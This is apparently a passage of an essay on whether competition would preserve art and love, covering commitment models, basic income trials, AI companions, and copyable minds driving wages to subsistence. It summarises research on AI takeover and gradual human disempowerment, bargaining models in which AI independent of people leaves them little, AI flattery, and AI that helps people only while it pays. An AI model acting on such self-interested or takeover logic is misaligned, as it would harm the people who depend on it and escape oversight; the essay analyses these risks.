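The economist Robert Frank explained in 1988 how falling in love could benefit people because it is not a calculation. He compared finding a partner to renting a flat. Nobody can inspect every flat in a city, so tenants and landlords settle for a good match, knowing that a better one may turn up. If either were free to leave as soon as one did, a tenant would be foolish to paint the walls. A lease solves this problem by making it expensive to leave. Couples face the same problem, and Frank thought that love solved it for them as a lease does for tenants and landlords.

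Suppose Ruth would have to give up her job and her city to live with Sam. Count the move as a loss of 6 and a lasting life together as a gain of 10. If he leaves her, she loses the 6 and gains nothing. If *q* is the chance that he stays, she should move only if 10 × *q* is more than 6, so she needs to be over 60% sure that he will stay.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Sam will meet someone who suits him better. If he calculates, he will leave if that happens, so *q* is only 40%, and Ruth can expect to lose 2 by moving. She should turn him down, however much he enjoys her company today. If he loves her and would stay anyway, she can expect to gain 4.

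Suppose also that Sam would give up as much as Ruth does, and that life with the better match would be worth 13 to him instead of 10.

| Sam | Ruth's expected gain if she moves | Does she move? | Sam's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates openly | −2 | No | 0 |
| Loves her | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Calculates but pretends to love her | −2 | Yes, by mistake | 5.8 |

If Sam loves Ruth, he may have to pass up a better match, but he still does better than if he openly weighed her against other matches, because then she would reject him. The economist Thomas Schelling had noticed that bargainers can gain by "a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Pinker gives the example of companies, which can borrow money because the law lets others sue them.

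The pretender does best if nobody detects him. If women detect and reject a third of pretenders, pretending earns about 3.9 on average, slightly less than love. So Frank's argument works only if love is hard to fake. In *Crazy Love*, Pinker advises against accepting a partner who wants you for rational reasons, and suggests looking for signs that people cannot easily control, such as flushed skin and changes in breathing. Years of small sacrifices are also good evidence, because they are wasted effort for anyone who plans to leave.

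Early experiments supported Frank's theory. Thinking about their love for a partner helped people put an attractive stranger out of their minds. But five studies in *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) count against part of the theory. Across 44 countries, people loved their partners more when the partners compared well with the available alternatives. When that comparison changed over time, their love changed too. Gelbart and colleagues compare this to a fridge lock that gets easier to open when the fridge is full of cake.

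One group of researchers proposes that love works mainly by putting rivals off. Their example is the badminton player Liu Yuchen, who proposed to his girlfriend in public at the 2024 Olympics. The ring came from a company that sells each customer only one in a lifetime, so any other woman he courts will know that he can never buy her one. In the researchers' last study, the more clearly an action showed love for a partner, the more it reduced other people's interest in the person who did it.

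These results make it doubtful that love ignores better offers, but love, like a lease, can be useful without being unbreakable. If love made Sam refuse only half of the better matches he met, he would stay 70% of the time, and Ruth would still gain by moving. Love may also make people judge their partners more generously, which would produce some of the same correlations. Love benefits people in either version, though in Gelbart and colleagues' version it depends more on how the partner compares with everyone else.

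### Children and friends

Children make a partner's loyalty more valuable. Human babies are helpless for years, and ancestral mothers usually had several dependent children at once, so they relied on help from fathers, grandmothers and others. A parent who could count on that help could raise more children than one without it. Savage and colleagues list other advantages of close bonds, including protection from predators and help in finding food and defending territory.

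Affection between unrelated people can benefit them in a similar way. Pinker retells a thought experiment about birds that can't remove ticks from the tops of their own heads. Birds that groom anyone lose out to cheats, which accept grooming and never return it, but birds that refuse to groom cheats can prosper. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that human friendship and gratitude grew out of such exchanges, and that sympathy draws people to those in the greatest need because the neediest will be the most grateful.

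Pinker argues that this account isn't cynical. People feel sympathy because the feeling helped their ancestors, which doesn't mean they expect it to help them. Once others became good at spotting false sympathy, real sympathy worked best. Competition can therefore produce people who truly love each other, and Frank's argument depends on their love being real.

### How much art and love competition would keep

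If these accounts are right, art and love at least sometimes help those who have them compete. But the accounts give reason to expect competition to preserve only the kinds of art and love that help, and only as much of them as helps. Which kinds of music it would preserve, and how much, depends on which theory of music is right.

| What music mainly does | What competition would keep | What it would not protect |
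|---|---|---|
| Attracts partners | Difficult playing in public | Playing alone, or after the search for a partner is over |
| Advertises an alliance | Loud, well-rehearsed group music | Quiet or private music |
| Shows a baby that it has attention | Simple songs from whoever is caring for it | Nearly everything else |
| Bonds the people making it | Songs that everyone can join in | Music too hard for most people to play or sing |
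| Nothing (a by-product) | The ability, while speech and hearing need it | The hours people spend on it |

A little practice may be enough to get the practical benefits of music. A fiddler who practises for a hundred hours may be good enough for village dances, and the next thousand hours may bring him no more food or friends. But if music is a contest, competition can push people to practise more than they would like. When every rival group rehearses for a month before a feast, a group that rehearses for a week looks weak. A crowded and quarrelsome island might then have more drumming than a peaceful one, though perhaps not the kind its people would choose.

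Competition does not favour writing a poem and then burning it, or caring for a dying stranger who has no family to be grateful. But it probably leaves less art and love unsupported than these cases suggest. A man who nurses a wife with dementia gets nothing back from her, but if he were the sort to leave when she fell ill, she might have had good reason not to marry him. Love, like Frank's lease, is worth committing to because it also covers the bad years. Neighbours who see him caring for her may also trust him more. Selection also has little effect on what people do once their children are grown, so a widow who paints at 75 will have about as many descendants as if she didn't, unless her grandchildren needed her help.

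These protections have gaps. Someone who was loyal only when others were watching would get most of the benefit with less effort. Competition gave people their love of music and of each other, but that offers little protection, because it did so under conditions that may not last. For example, a recording can soothe a baby while its parents are busy elsewhere, and minds that could be copied might not have babies at all.

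Many people would also say that they most value the art and love that competition does not protect because they bring no return. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems and published about ten, and few of her readers think less of the unpublished ones because they earned her nothing. People admire a husband who sits at his ill wife's bedside more than a suitor who buys an expensive ring, and they admire the husband less if they learn that he was hoping for an inheritance. If people value love partly because someone gives without return, learning that love is useful cannot completely reassure them, because it would show only that competition protects the love that does bring a return. But people also value art and love that may be useful. Most parents would be sorry to lose lullabies and weddings, whether or not these benefit anyone's descendants.

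## What people would do with the income and time AI could free

Emily Dickinson could write poems that earned her nothing because her family supported her. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that most people in the richer countries would have that kind of freedom within a hundred years. He expected their standard of living to rise between four and eight times if there were no major wars and no great increase in population, which takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought people would then share the remaining work by working fifteen hours a week, partly because most of them would be unhappy without any work.

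Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought growth could soon meet the absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable. He dreaded the leisure this would bring, because he thought most of the rich of his day, who already had it, had failed disastrously to find a use for it. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph that looked forward to a heaven full of music in which she would do none of the singing. Keynes thought life would be tolerable only for those who did sing, and that few people could.

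His growth forecast was roughly right. Since 1930, despite a world war, income per person has risen about four- or fivefold in Britain and about sevenfold in the United States, yet a full-time job still commonly takes about 40 hours a week. If an hour's work buys five times as much as it did then, goods that took 48 hours to earn in 1930 would take under ten today. Most people have taken the gain mainly as more and better goods.

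Robin Hanson's *Keynes' Forager Future* (2012) argues that Keynes noticed the desire for status but assumed people would agree to suppress it. In practice, nations still compete for rank and individuals still work full time for it. Hanson also expects the abundance to end once a new technology lets population grow faster than wealth. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) instead attributes continued full-time work to distribution, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. If distribution is the main reason, ordinary people should work much less when given money.

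### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with cash payments in Texas and Illinois. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

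Recipients worked 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less, while other recipients showed no clear change.

Participants also kept time diaries on a phone app, in 15-minute intervals. Recipients spent most of their freed time on leisure and some on travel. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even a small increase in the time parents spent on childcare. They also found no clear change in how long people spent with friends, with their children or alone. The closest to a clear change was a decrease in time spent with the boss. Recipients reported greater wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

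These results count against the idea that extra money readily leads to affection, but they are weaker evidence about the world Keynes imagined. An hour and 24 minutes a week is only 12 minutes a day. The payments had an end date, so anyone who left a job would soon need another, and many jobs don't offer shorter hours. At the start, 44% of employed participants said they would prefer to work either more or fewer hours. People also get less from a free afternoon when all their friends are at work.

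The small drop in hours fits Hanson's view better than Project Syndicate's, and OpenResearch found that the money made recipients consider work more important. But people in a household living on about $42,000 may keep working to pay for a car or a dentist rather than to outrank others.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland tested a basic income on people who already knew what they wanted more time for. From August 2022 to February 2026, it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, while about 1,000 others served as a control group (Baker 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*).

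After two years, according to the Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts*, recipients were spending 11 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) breaks this down into 5.3 hours making work, 2.9 on research and experiment, and the rest on other parts of the practice. Creatives Unite and RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts* give these comparisons:

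| | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week making work | Nearly 24 | 19 |
| No arts work in the past six months | 4–5.5% | 13.5% |
| Felt downhearted or depressed | 54% | 75% |
| Life satisfaction (out of 10) | 7 | 6 |
| Could live from arts work alone | 31% | 22% |

Artists who received a basic income in Ireland's pilot scheme shifted from other work towards art. The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* summarises a cost-benefit study, which found that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by over €500 while their income from other work fell by around €280. The study valued the scheme's benefits at about €100 million. Most of that, almost €80 million, was the artists' own improved wellbeing, while the value to audiences was €16.9 million.

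This is strong evidence because recipients were chosen at random, so they started out no more talented or ambitious than the control group. But the artists reported their own hours and moods, and they knew good results might help keep the payments going.

In the control group, which got no such help, more than three-quarters of the artists could not live from arts work alone, yet they still spent 19 hours a week on it. Low pay was wearing some of them down, though, and the share who had done no arts work in the past six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years.

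Ireland has since made the programme permanent. It will pay 2,000 artists for three years, with a three-month tapering-off period at the end, and then choose a different 2,000. Unlike the New Deal projects, it does not require murals or concerts in return. More than 10,000 people applied, and by 4 December 2026 officials had selected 1,247. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) attributes the delay to appeals from rejected applicants. Baker, who supports a basic income for everyone, complains that the permanent scheme is as temporary for its beneficiaries as the pilot was.

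### Why abundance might not reach everyone

AI could in principle make payments like these affordable everywhere. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it could produce enough for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. They also warn that whoever controls the most powerful AI might take over.

Some things would stay scarce no matter how cheap manufactured goods became. If everyone in a city earned twice as much and nobody built more flats, rents could double, and a drummer still couldn't afford a room where the neighbours can't hear. Only one choir can be the best in the county. Attention is limited too. If a million people listen to music for an hour a day and the number of songs rises tenfold, the average song would get a tenth as much listening.

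Energy may be the most serious case, because AI uses so much of it. The economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because there will never be enough AI to do all the work. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports that he allows an exception. If companies can turn energy into more computing, they might profit from outbidding people for the energy people need to live.

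People also need an income to buy even cheap goods. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers get 50 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000. If the workers' share falls to 10%, they get 100 units, twice as much as before. If it falls to 2%, they get only 20, and the other 980 go to whoever owns the machines. Workers without savings are worse off than before if their share falls below 5%.

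In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of income in 1970 to a little over half in the early 2020s. Most of the decline came before modern AI. Output per person more than doubled over the same period, so workers as a group still earned more, though these figures don't show how evenly the earnings were distributed among them. Some economists expect a much larger decline if AI can do every task, because nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

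### Whether institutions would still serve people

People without wages could still live well if governments taxed the owners of AI and shared out the money, but this might not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed, and that reason would weaken if its revenue came from data centres and its security from drones.

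In this scenario, firms replace workers with AI because their rivals do, officials hand decisions to AI systems that make better ones, and AI produces more and more of the culture. None of this requires an AI to seize power. It resembles Alexander's coffee plantation, which had to treat its workers decently until there were five applicants for every job.

Sahoo (2026, *Memetic Capture*) considers culture the most dangerous part of this, because people notice when they lose a job but may not notice when their tastes and values change. Customs that ruined a community used to die out with it, which put a weak limit on how harmful they could become. Songs and ideas that AI systems produce and pass on have no such limit. Sahoo offers no data for this argument, and it is hard to test because people's contentment could be either a symptom of the problem or evidence against it.

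In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the decline. People argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change how societies use them. For most of history, it would have been unusual for a society to slide towards irrelevance without serious opposition, and Jedlička expects major conflict, perhaps well before AI can replace everyone.

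He is probably right that the slide would not be smooth. But resistance has often worked through strikes, boycotts and votes, which put pressure on employers and governments because they depend on the people taking part. If AI removes that dependence, later resistance will be weaker than earlier resistance, so the objection is strongest for the next few years and weakens after that.

### A model of the human share

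Mohseni turns the point about dependence into a bargaining model. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share *x*. If they cooperate, the AI produces κ × (1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. Without human help, it can use all the resources but produces only κ × θ, where θ measures how independent of people it is. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare gains from cooperating only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so people can get at most 1 − θ. Capability cancels out of this comparison, so a more capable AI need not leave people with a smaller share unless it is also more independent of them.

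AI also makes resources more useful to people. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if each unit becomes *s* times as productive for people, they need a share of only 1/*s* to be as well off as before AI.

| AI's independence (θ) | Most that people can get | Enough if *s* = 5 (they need 20%)? | Enough if *s* = 50 (they need 2%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | No | Yes |
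| 99% | 1% | No | No |
| 100% | 0% | No | No |

These are upper limits, because an AI that bargains hard enough can leave people with only what they need to keep working. People who compete to supply the same thing get no more than they would without a deal.

Mohseni assumes that as AI improves, it will need people less, and people will be less able to threaten it with losses that matter. But new kinds of human work might keep appearing. People also end up worse off than before only if AI takes things they already have or outbids them for those things. If it doesn't compete for their land or energy, they can carry on as before. By contrast, most American horses disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, because they lived on land and feed that their owners could use for something else.

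The model also applies if AI remains an obedient tool. Everyone else then bargains with whoever controls it, and depends on how much those people care about them. A small group that owned all the chips, for instance, could stay rich long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

People far poorer than today's Americans have had art and love, so falling below the pre-AI standard of living would not by itself end either. Competition for land, food and energy is the greater danger, because it could push people towards the kind of hunger that made participants in the Minnesota laboratory lose interest in their friends.

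### Selling art and making it

AI already competes with people who sell art. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of its new music. These tracks made up only about 0.5% of listening, and most of those plays were fraudulent. If a service divides a fixed sum among musicians according to plays, AI tracks with 0.5% of the plays receive 0.5% of the money, however many are uploaded.

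Work made to order is probably more exposed to AI, since an advertiser who needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar may not care who plays it. A 2024 study for CISAC, the international federation of authors' and composers' societies, forecast that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC campaigns for its members to be paid when companies train AI on their work, so it stood to benefit from a high figure.

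People can keep making art after they lose the income from it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. A woman who sings in a choir loses nothing when a machine can sing better, because she goes for the singing and the company. The Irish control group also kept making art that did not earn them a living.

If artists weren't paid, people would mainly lose art that takes years of full-time training or many people working together. A violinist who has to earn a living some other way can still play at weddings, but may never become good enough to perform a concerto. A guitarist who records music for advertisements may use the fees to pay for an album. If AI replaced that work but guitarists had another secure income, they might make more albums than before.

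### AI companions

Love is harder to replace with a cheaper version, but companies are trying to sell one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

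This result is reassuring about casual use, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion and keep it for years, since researchers told these participants to use one. With only 183 people, the trial could also easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with people more.

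Studies of heavier use are less reassuring but harder to interpret. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This link may not be causal either, because someone whose friends have moved away may both feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

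AI also affects love between people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was much higher when people talked about relationships. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were courting. Claude wrote full messages, including emojis, and gave advice such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged.

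Users rated conversations with this kind of risk more favorably than usual, so a company that trains its AI to please them may increase the risk. Some users who sent AI-written messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could not see how the recipients reacted. But if expressions of love are convincing partly because they are hard to fake, an AI that writes tender messages in seconds makes such messages weaker evidence of love, even for couples who write their own.

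## Competition among minds that can be copied

Incomes have stayed ahead of population for two centuries partly because richer families have had fewer children. Population growth need not slow in the same way among *copyable minds*, which are AI systems or emulated human brains that can be duplicated as fast as hardware allows. A brain emulation, which nobody has made yet, would be a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, while a copy of a program that can already do the job needs only a computer to run on. Companies already run copies in bulk. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem that September.

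### How copying would lower wages

Income per person rises only while output grows faster than population. Suppose wages start at 100 times the cost of running a mind and vary with the square root of capital per worker, so that four times as many workers sharing the same machines and buildings each earn half as much. Making a copy is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run, so copying continues until wages fall to that cost.

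| Minds (start = 1) | Wage as a multiple of running cost | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

A population has to double about 13 times to grow 10,000-fold. At Malthus's rate of one doubling every 25 years, this would take people about 330 years. Minds that doubled every month would need a little over 13 months. The economy would then produce 100 times as much, and the owners of capital would be about 100 times richer, but each worker would earn just enough to keep running. If capital doubled every year, wages would take only about five weeks longer to fall to that level.

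It would not help much if most minds refused to be copied. If only one in a million agreed, its copies would need about 33 doublings instead of 13, which would still take under three years at one doubling a month. Cheaper hardware would not help for long, because if running costs halved, two more doublings would cancel the gain. If chips ran short, minds would bid up chip rents until the rent absorbed their wages.

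New technology could keep wages up for a while, especially with so many minds working on it. But to hold wages steady in this example, it would have to make workers about 41% more productive every time their numbers doubled. Robin Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that such growth cannot continue forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and he thought our descendants would have only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to work with by then.

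Hanson's conclusion doesn't depend on copying. He pointed out that some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have many children even in rich countries. He expected such groups to outgrow the economy eventually unless "strong central controls" prevented it. Copying would mainly make this happen much sooner.

He called the present a dream time because wealth lets people live long and happily even when they act on false beliefs or on values that leave them with fewer descendants. He also thought that people evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times, since allies and a good reputation are among the few investments that last until bad times. If so, a permanent return to subsistence would reduce generosity. But there is evidence that, among poor societies, those under more stress over food tended to have stronger customs of sharing.

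Some of Hanson's readers doubted that the return to subsistence was inevitable. One commented that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction where it causes problems. A forum post, *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, started a list of ways to avoid living near subsistence and warned against calling an outcome inevitable just because one can't think of many exceptions. These are good reasons to doubt that copying would go unchecked, but they don't change what unchecked copying would do to wages.

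People who lived on their wages would have to compete with the copies. Nick Bostrom describes a possible exception in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in the blog post *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* Some customers might pay extra for human artists, athletes or lovers, as people now do for handmade goods. That would keep some human artists in work, but only as many as the owners of capital, or people with other income, were willing to pay for.

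### Bostrom's two scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes what competition might do to the copies themselves. In one scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", emulated minds find it cheaper to hire specialised software than to do their own thinking. A mind first rents a module that does arithmetic better than it can, and later hires others to put its thoughts into words and manage its affairs. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient ones. The result may be a busy, sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious.

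People today can't hand over most of their thinking, even if they would benefit. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists this among the human inabilities that technology could remove. On this view, some of what people value has lasted because they had no way to give it up, whether or not it was useful.

The scenario depends on whether a set of rented parts would work better than a whole mind, and whether a mind could lose consciousness without losing anything useful. Bostrom acknowledged that something roughly like a human mind might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, but saw no good reason to count on it.

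In Bostrom's other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have no time for humour, love, games, art or friendship. These activities helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but he feared that in future the most competitive life might consist of endless repetitive work. The wage example shows how little room there could be for anything else. If a mind must work all the time to earn its running cost, spending one hour in ten on music would leave it able to cover only 90% of that cost. To make up the difference, the music would have to make the other nine hours at least 11% more productive.

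Whether such a mind disappears depends on what it owns as well as what it earns. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, which are losing nearly all influence and ceasing to exist. Suppose a poet owns 1% of the world's capital, earns 5% a year on it, and spends half of that return on living and writing, while everyone else reinvests everything. After a century, the poet is nearly 12 times richer and can spend more on poetry than ever, but it has lost nearly all its influence because its share of the world's capital has fallen below a tenth of 1%. A poet who depends on wages may cease to exist. The rich poet could too, if growth stopped or its rivals took its property. That risk would be greatest if the rivals had what Carl Shulman and Joe Carlsmith call locust-like values, which aim only at growth and the consumption of resources.

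Selection could also work faster on copies than on people. Artists fell from 99% of Alexander's rats to half in 90 generations, which would take people about 2,250 years. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deploying an AI system as a generation and estimate that it takes three months to a year, so the same decline would take AI systems 22 to 90 years.

Among people, an art can stay common even when artists have fewer children, because others take it up. Exact copying would also reduce this recruitment, since a copy starts with the habits of its original. A copy of a mind that doesn't sing could still learn to, but employers could go back and copy the version from before it learned.

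Hanson's forecast for emulations is less bleak than Bostrom's. He expects most of them to be copies of about a thousand very able and hard-working people. He thinks the copies would still have friends, lovers and some leisure because their minds would be close to human. Both forecasts can be right at different times. Early emulations would need human motives because nobody would know how to run a human brain without them. Bostrom's scenarios become more likely once engineers can take minds apart and rebuild them.

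### Whether life at subsistence could be happy

Hanson wrote *Lift Up Your Eyes* for people who kept asking why a future of trillions of poor emulations didn't horrify him. He replied that "poor folks do smile" and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. As evidence, he recommended a documentary about joy and mourning in Haiti, though he had not yet seen it. He later added a ranking in which the five happiest places were Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico.

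This evidence is weak because the film-makers set out to show a happier side of Haiti, and rankings vary a lot with the question asked. Nigeria's population was also growing quickly, so most Nigerians were living above subsistence in Malthus's sense. Better surveys do find satisfied people in communities with very little cash, but Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that poor people don't share the romantic view of living on very little.

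This is partly because people get used to hardship. According to a Brookings essay on happiness research, Afghans are about as happy as Latin Americans and 20% more likely than Cubans to smile on a given day. An emulation would presumably start with the same ability to adapt. It would also never need to be hungry, cold or ill, so it could avoid what made the Minnesota volunteers so miserable.

But a copy would be short of free time, which many poor people have. The Haitians in Hanson's example had households full of relatives, children who played outside all day, and a tradition of telling stories. A villager gives up very little income by spending an evening on stories, especially after dark or between harvests. A copy has to pay for every hour it runs, so at subsistence an evening of stories would cost it an evening's wages.

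In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns against judging emulations' lives by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones again. He points out that engineers could adjust an emulation's mood directly, so its owners would probably choose whichever mood made it work best. That might be cheerfulness, but we can't learn this from surveys of humans, because nobody chose human moods to maximise profit.

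Even if Hanson is right that the copies would be happy, they might be happy without art or love. *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson's observation that people expect to choose money over sleep, leisure, friends and family even when they think this will make them less happy. Selection acts on what minds do, so it could favour those that choose work over friends whether or not they enjoy it.

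### Whether love and music would still be useful

Art and love may have lasted among people because they were useful as signals. Bostrom doubted that this usefulness would preserve them among minds that can be copied. Copies need no mates, so they have no reason to sing or write poems to attract one. People also use displays to prove their ability or loyalty, but an audit of a mind could do that with fewer resources.

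The other explanations for music face similar problems. Minds that start out as adults have no babies to soothe. A hundred copies of one mind may not need to drum together for a month to show they can cooperate, since everyone knows they think alike. Music might still bring unrelated minds closer if they kept the human response to rhythm and had no quicker way to build trust.

Audits would have a mixed effect on love. In the example of Ruth deciding whether to move for Sam, an auditor who could read Sam's mind would prevent him from fooling her by faking love. But Sam could make Ruth just as safe without loving her, by installing a rule in his own mind against leaving. Audits would therefore reward any form of commitment, not only love.

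The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) is more hopeful. In a talk in San Diego that December, he argued that the usual story that competition destroys all values can't be right, because fierce competition produced human values. People who helped each other did better than people who fought alone, so affection and friendship spread. Anger and envy helped people punish cheats, while play and curiosity helped them learn. Millidge thinks slack contributed little, because creatures that drift away from what works mostly become strange rather than good.

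He also argued that competition produces variety. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Copyable minds might stay varied for the same reason. If nearly every worker were fast and careless, for example, a slow and careful one could charge more. But there can be great variety without art, as among plankton, so this argument is less reassuring than the one about cooperation.

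Millidge thinks human-like values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI might remove several of them.

| What cooperative values depend on | What might change with AI |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One becomes much stronger than the others |
| Both sides can gain from a deal | Agents with a single goal each, such as paperclips or staplers, have less to trade |
| Agents have to guard against cheating | Minds that can read each other make cheating impossible |
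| Agents remember each other and meet again | AI may have better memories than people |
| Agents can communicate | AI may do this better too, by sending thoughts directly |
| Nobody can work out the best move every time | Agents calculate when to cheat instead of following rules such as "do not steal" |

Minds have more reason to be honest when they are likely to deal with each other again. Suppose two minds each earn 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a mind that cheats an honest partner earns 5. If a victim never trusts the cheat again, honesty earns at least as much as cheating only when the chance of another deal is at least 50%. A copy made for one afternoon's work and then deleted has no next deal to lose, so it has a reason to be honest only if others will hold its original or its fellow copies responsible.

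AI may therefore cooperate better than people and still lose the values that grew out of human cooperation. Millidge accepts that if cheating became impossible, many human values would disappear because nobody would need them, though he thinks that might be a good thing. He also suggests that minds might merge instead of trading. If enough of them merged, they could form a singleton, a single power with no outside competitors.

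One reader of the talk distinguished valuing friendship for itself from being friendly because it is useful. People easily drop habits that are merely useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive, and a mind that was friendly only for its own advantage would betray its allies as soon as betrayal benefited it more. Another reader compared such minds to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody would want a world inhabited only by corporations. Someone who seems to be Millidge conceded in reply that competition does not always produce goodness, and that the cooperation it produces need not include humans.

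Millidge is right about the past, since people and many other mammals became affectionate under fierce competition. But their brains couldn't calculate every advantage, read each other's thoughts or rewrite their own motives. Real attachment was a good way to get reliable cooperation under those limits. It may not be the best way for minds that don't have them.

### Whether AI would compete like a living thing

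All of this assumes that AI systems would compete for resources roughly as organisms do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that today's systems don't. Animals want food, safety and dominance because those that failed to look after themselves died out. A chatbot doesn't maintain itself, and its goals come from its users. People keep the systems that are useful to them, so Heylighen expects AI to become submissive rather than domineering. He sees flattery as the danger, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can make a troubled person's delusions worse.

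Heylighen's argument fairly describes how people choose chatbots, but it is less reassuring about art and love. In Alexander's story, the rats lost their art although none wanted to dominate the island. If companies make more copies of whichever system does the most work for the least electricity, systems that spend effort on anything else will become rarer, even if they are submissive. The argument is also weaker if AI systems come to depend less on people.

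In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system can use all its resources to copy itself or use some to help people. Helping slows its growth in normal times. But copies of the same system can all fail together, for example because of a shared fault, and people may choose to repair the ones that helped them. Helping people then works like insurance, and selection can favour it even though the AI has no concern for anyone.

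The protection fades as AI systems multiply, because people have only so much repair work to offer. If people always repair the right systems, and offer no other reward, the share of an AI's actions that selection makes helpful is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *a*,

or zero if that is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, *c* is the fraction of its resources that the AI gives up by helping, and *a* is the AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of the human help available to each copy. Suppose *p* is 5%, *c* is 10% and *a* starts at 10%. Each time the number of copies doubles, the human help per copy halves, so *a* doubles.

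| AI copies (start = 1) | Self-repair relative to human help (*a*) | Helpful share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% |
| 4 | 40% | 12% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% |

The AI in this example stops helping people only because there are more copies and each has less to gain from human goodwill, not because it gets better at repairing itself. If it could keep growing without people, the loss of its help would be permanent. Otherwise, failures would reduce the number of copies again, and helping people could once more benefit the AI. People could also die out while the AI was still helping them, because the amount of help that is best for its growth may be less than they need to survive.

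Lo and Zhao present these results as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *a*. The model also treats helpfulness as something AI systems inherit, whereas a company could retrain a system that had stopped helping. The results do suggest that selection would favour systems that always helped if people also rewarded helpful systems in normal times, with enough extra computing power to make up for what they lose by helping. But someone has to check which systems deserve the reward. In the model, if everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, the people who check gradually lose out to those who leave it to others.

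## How goods that do not pay could be protected

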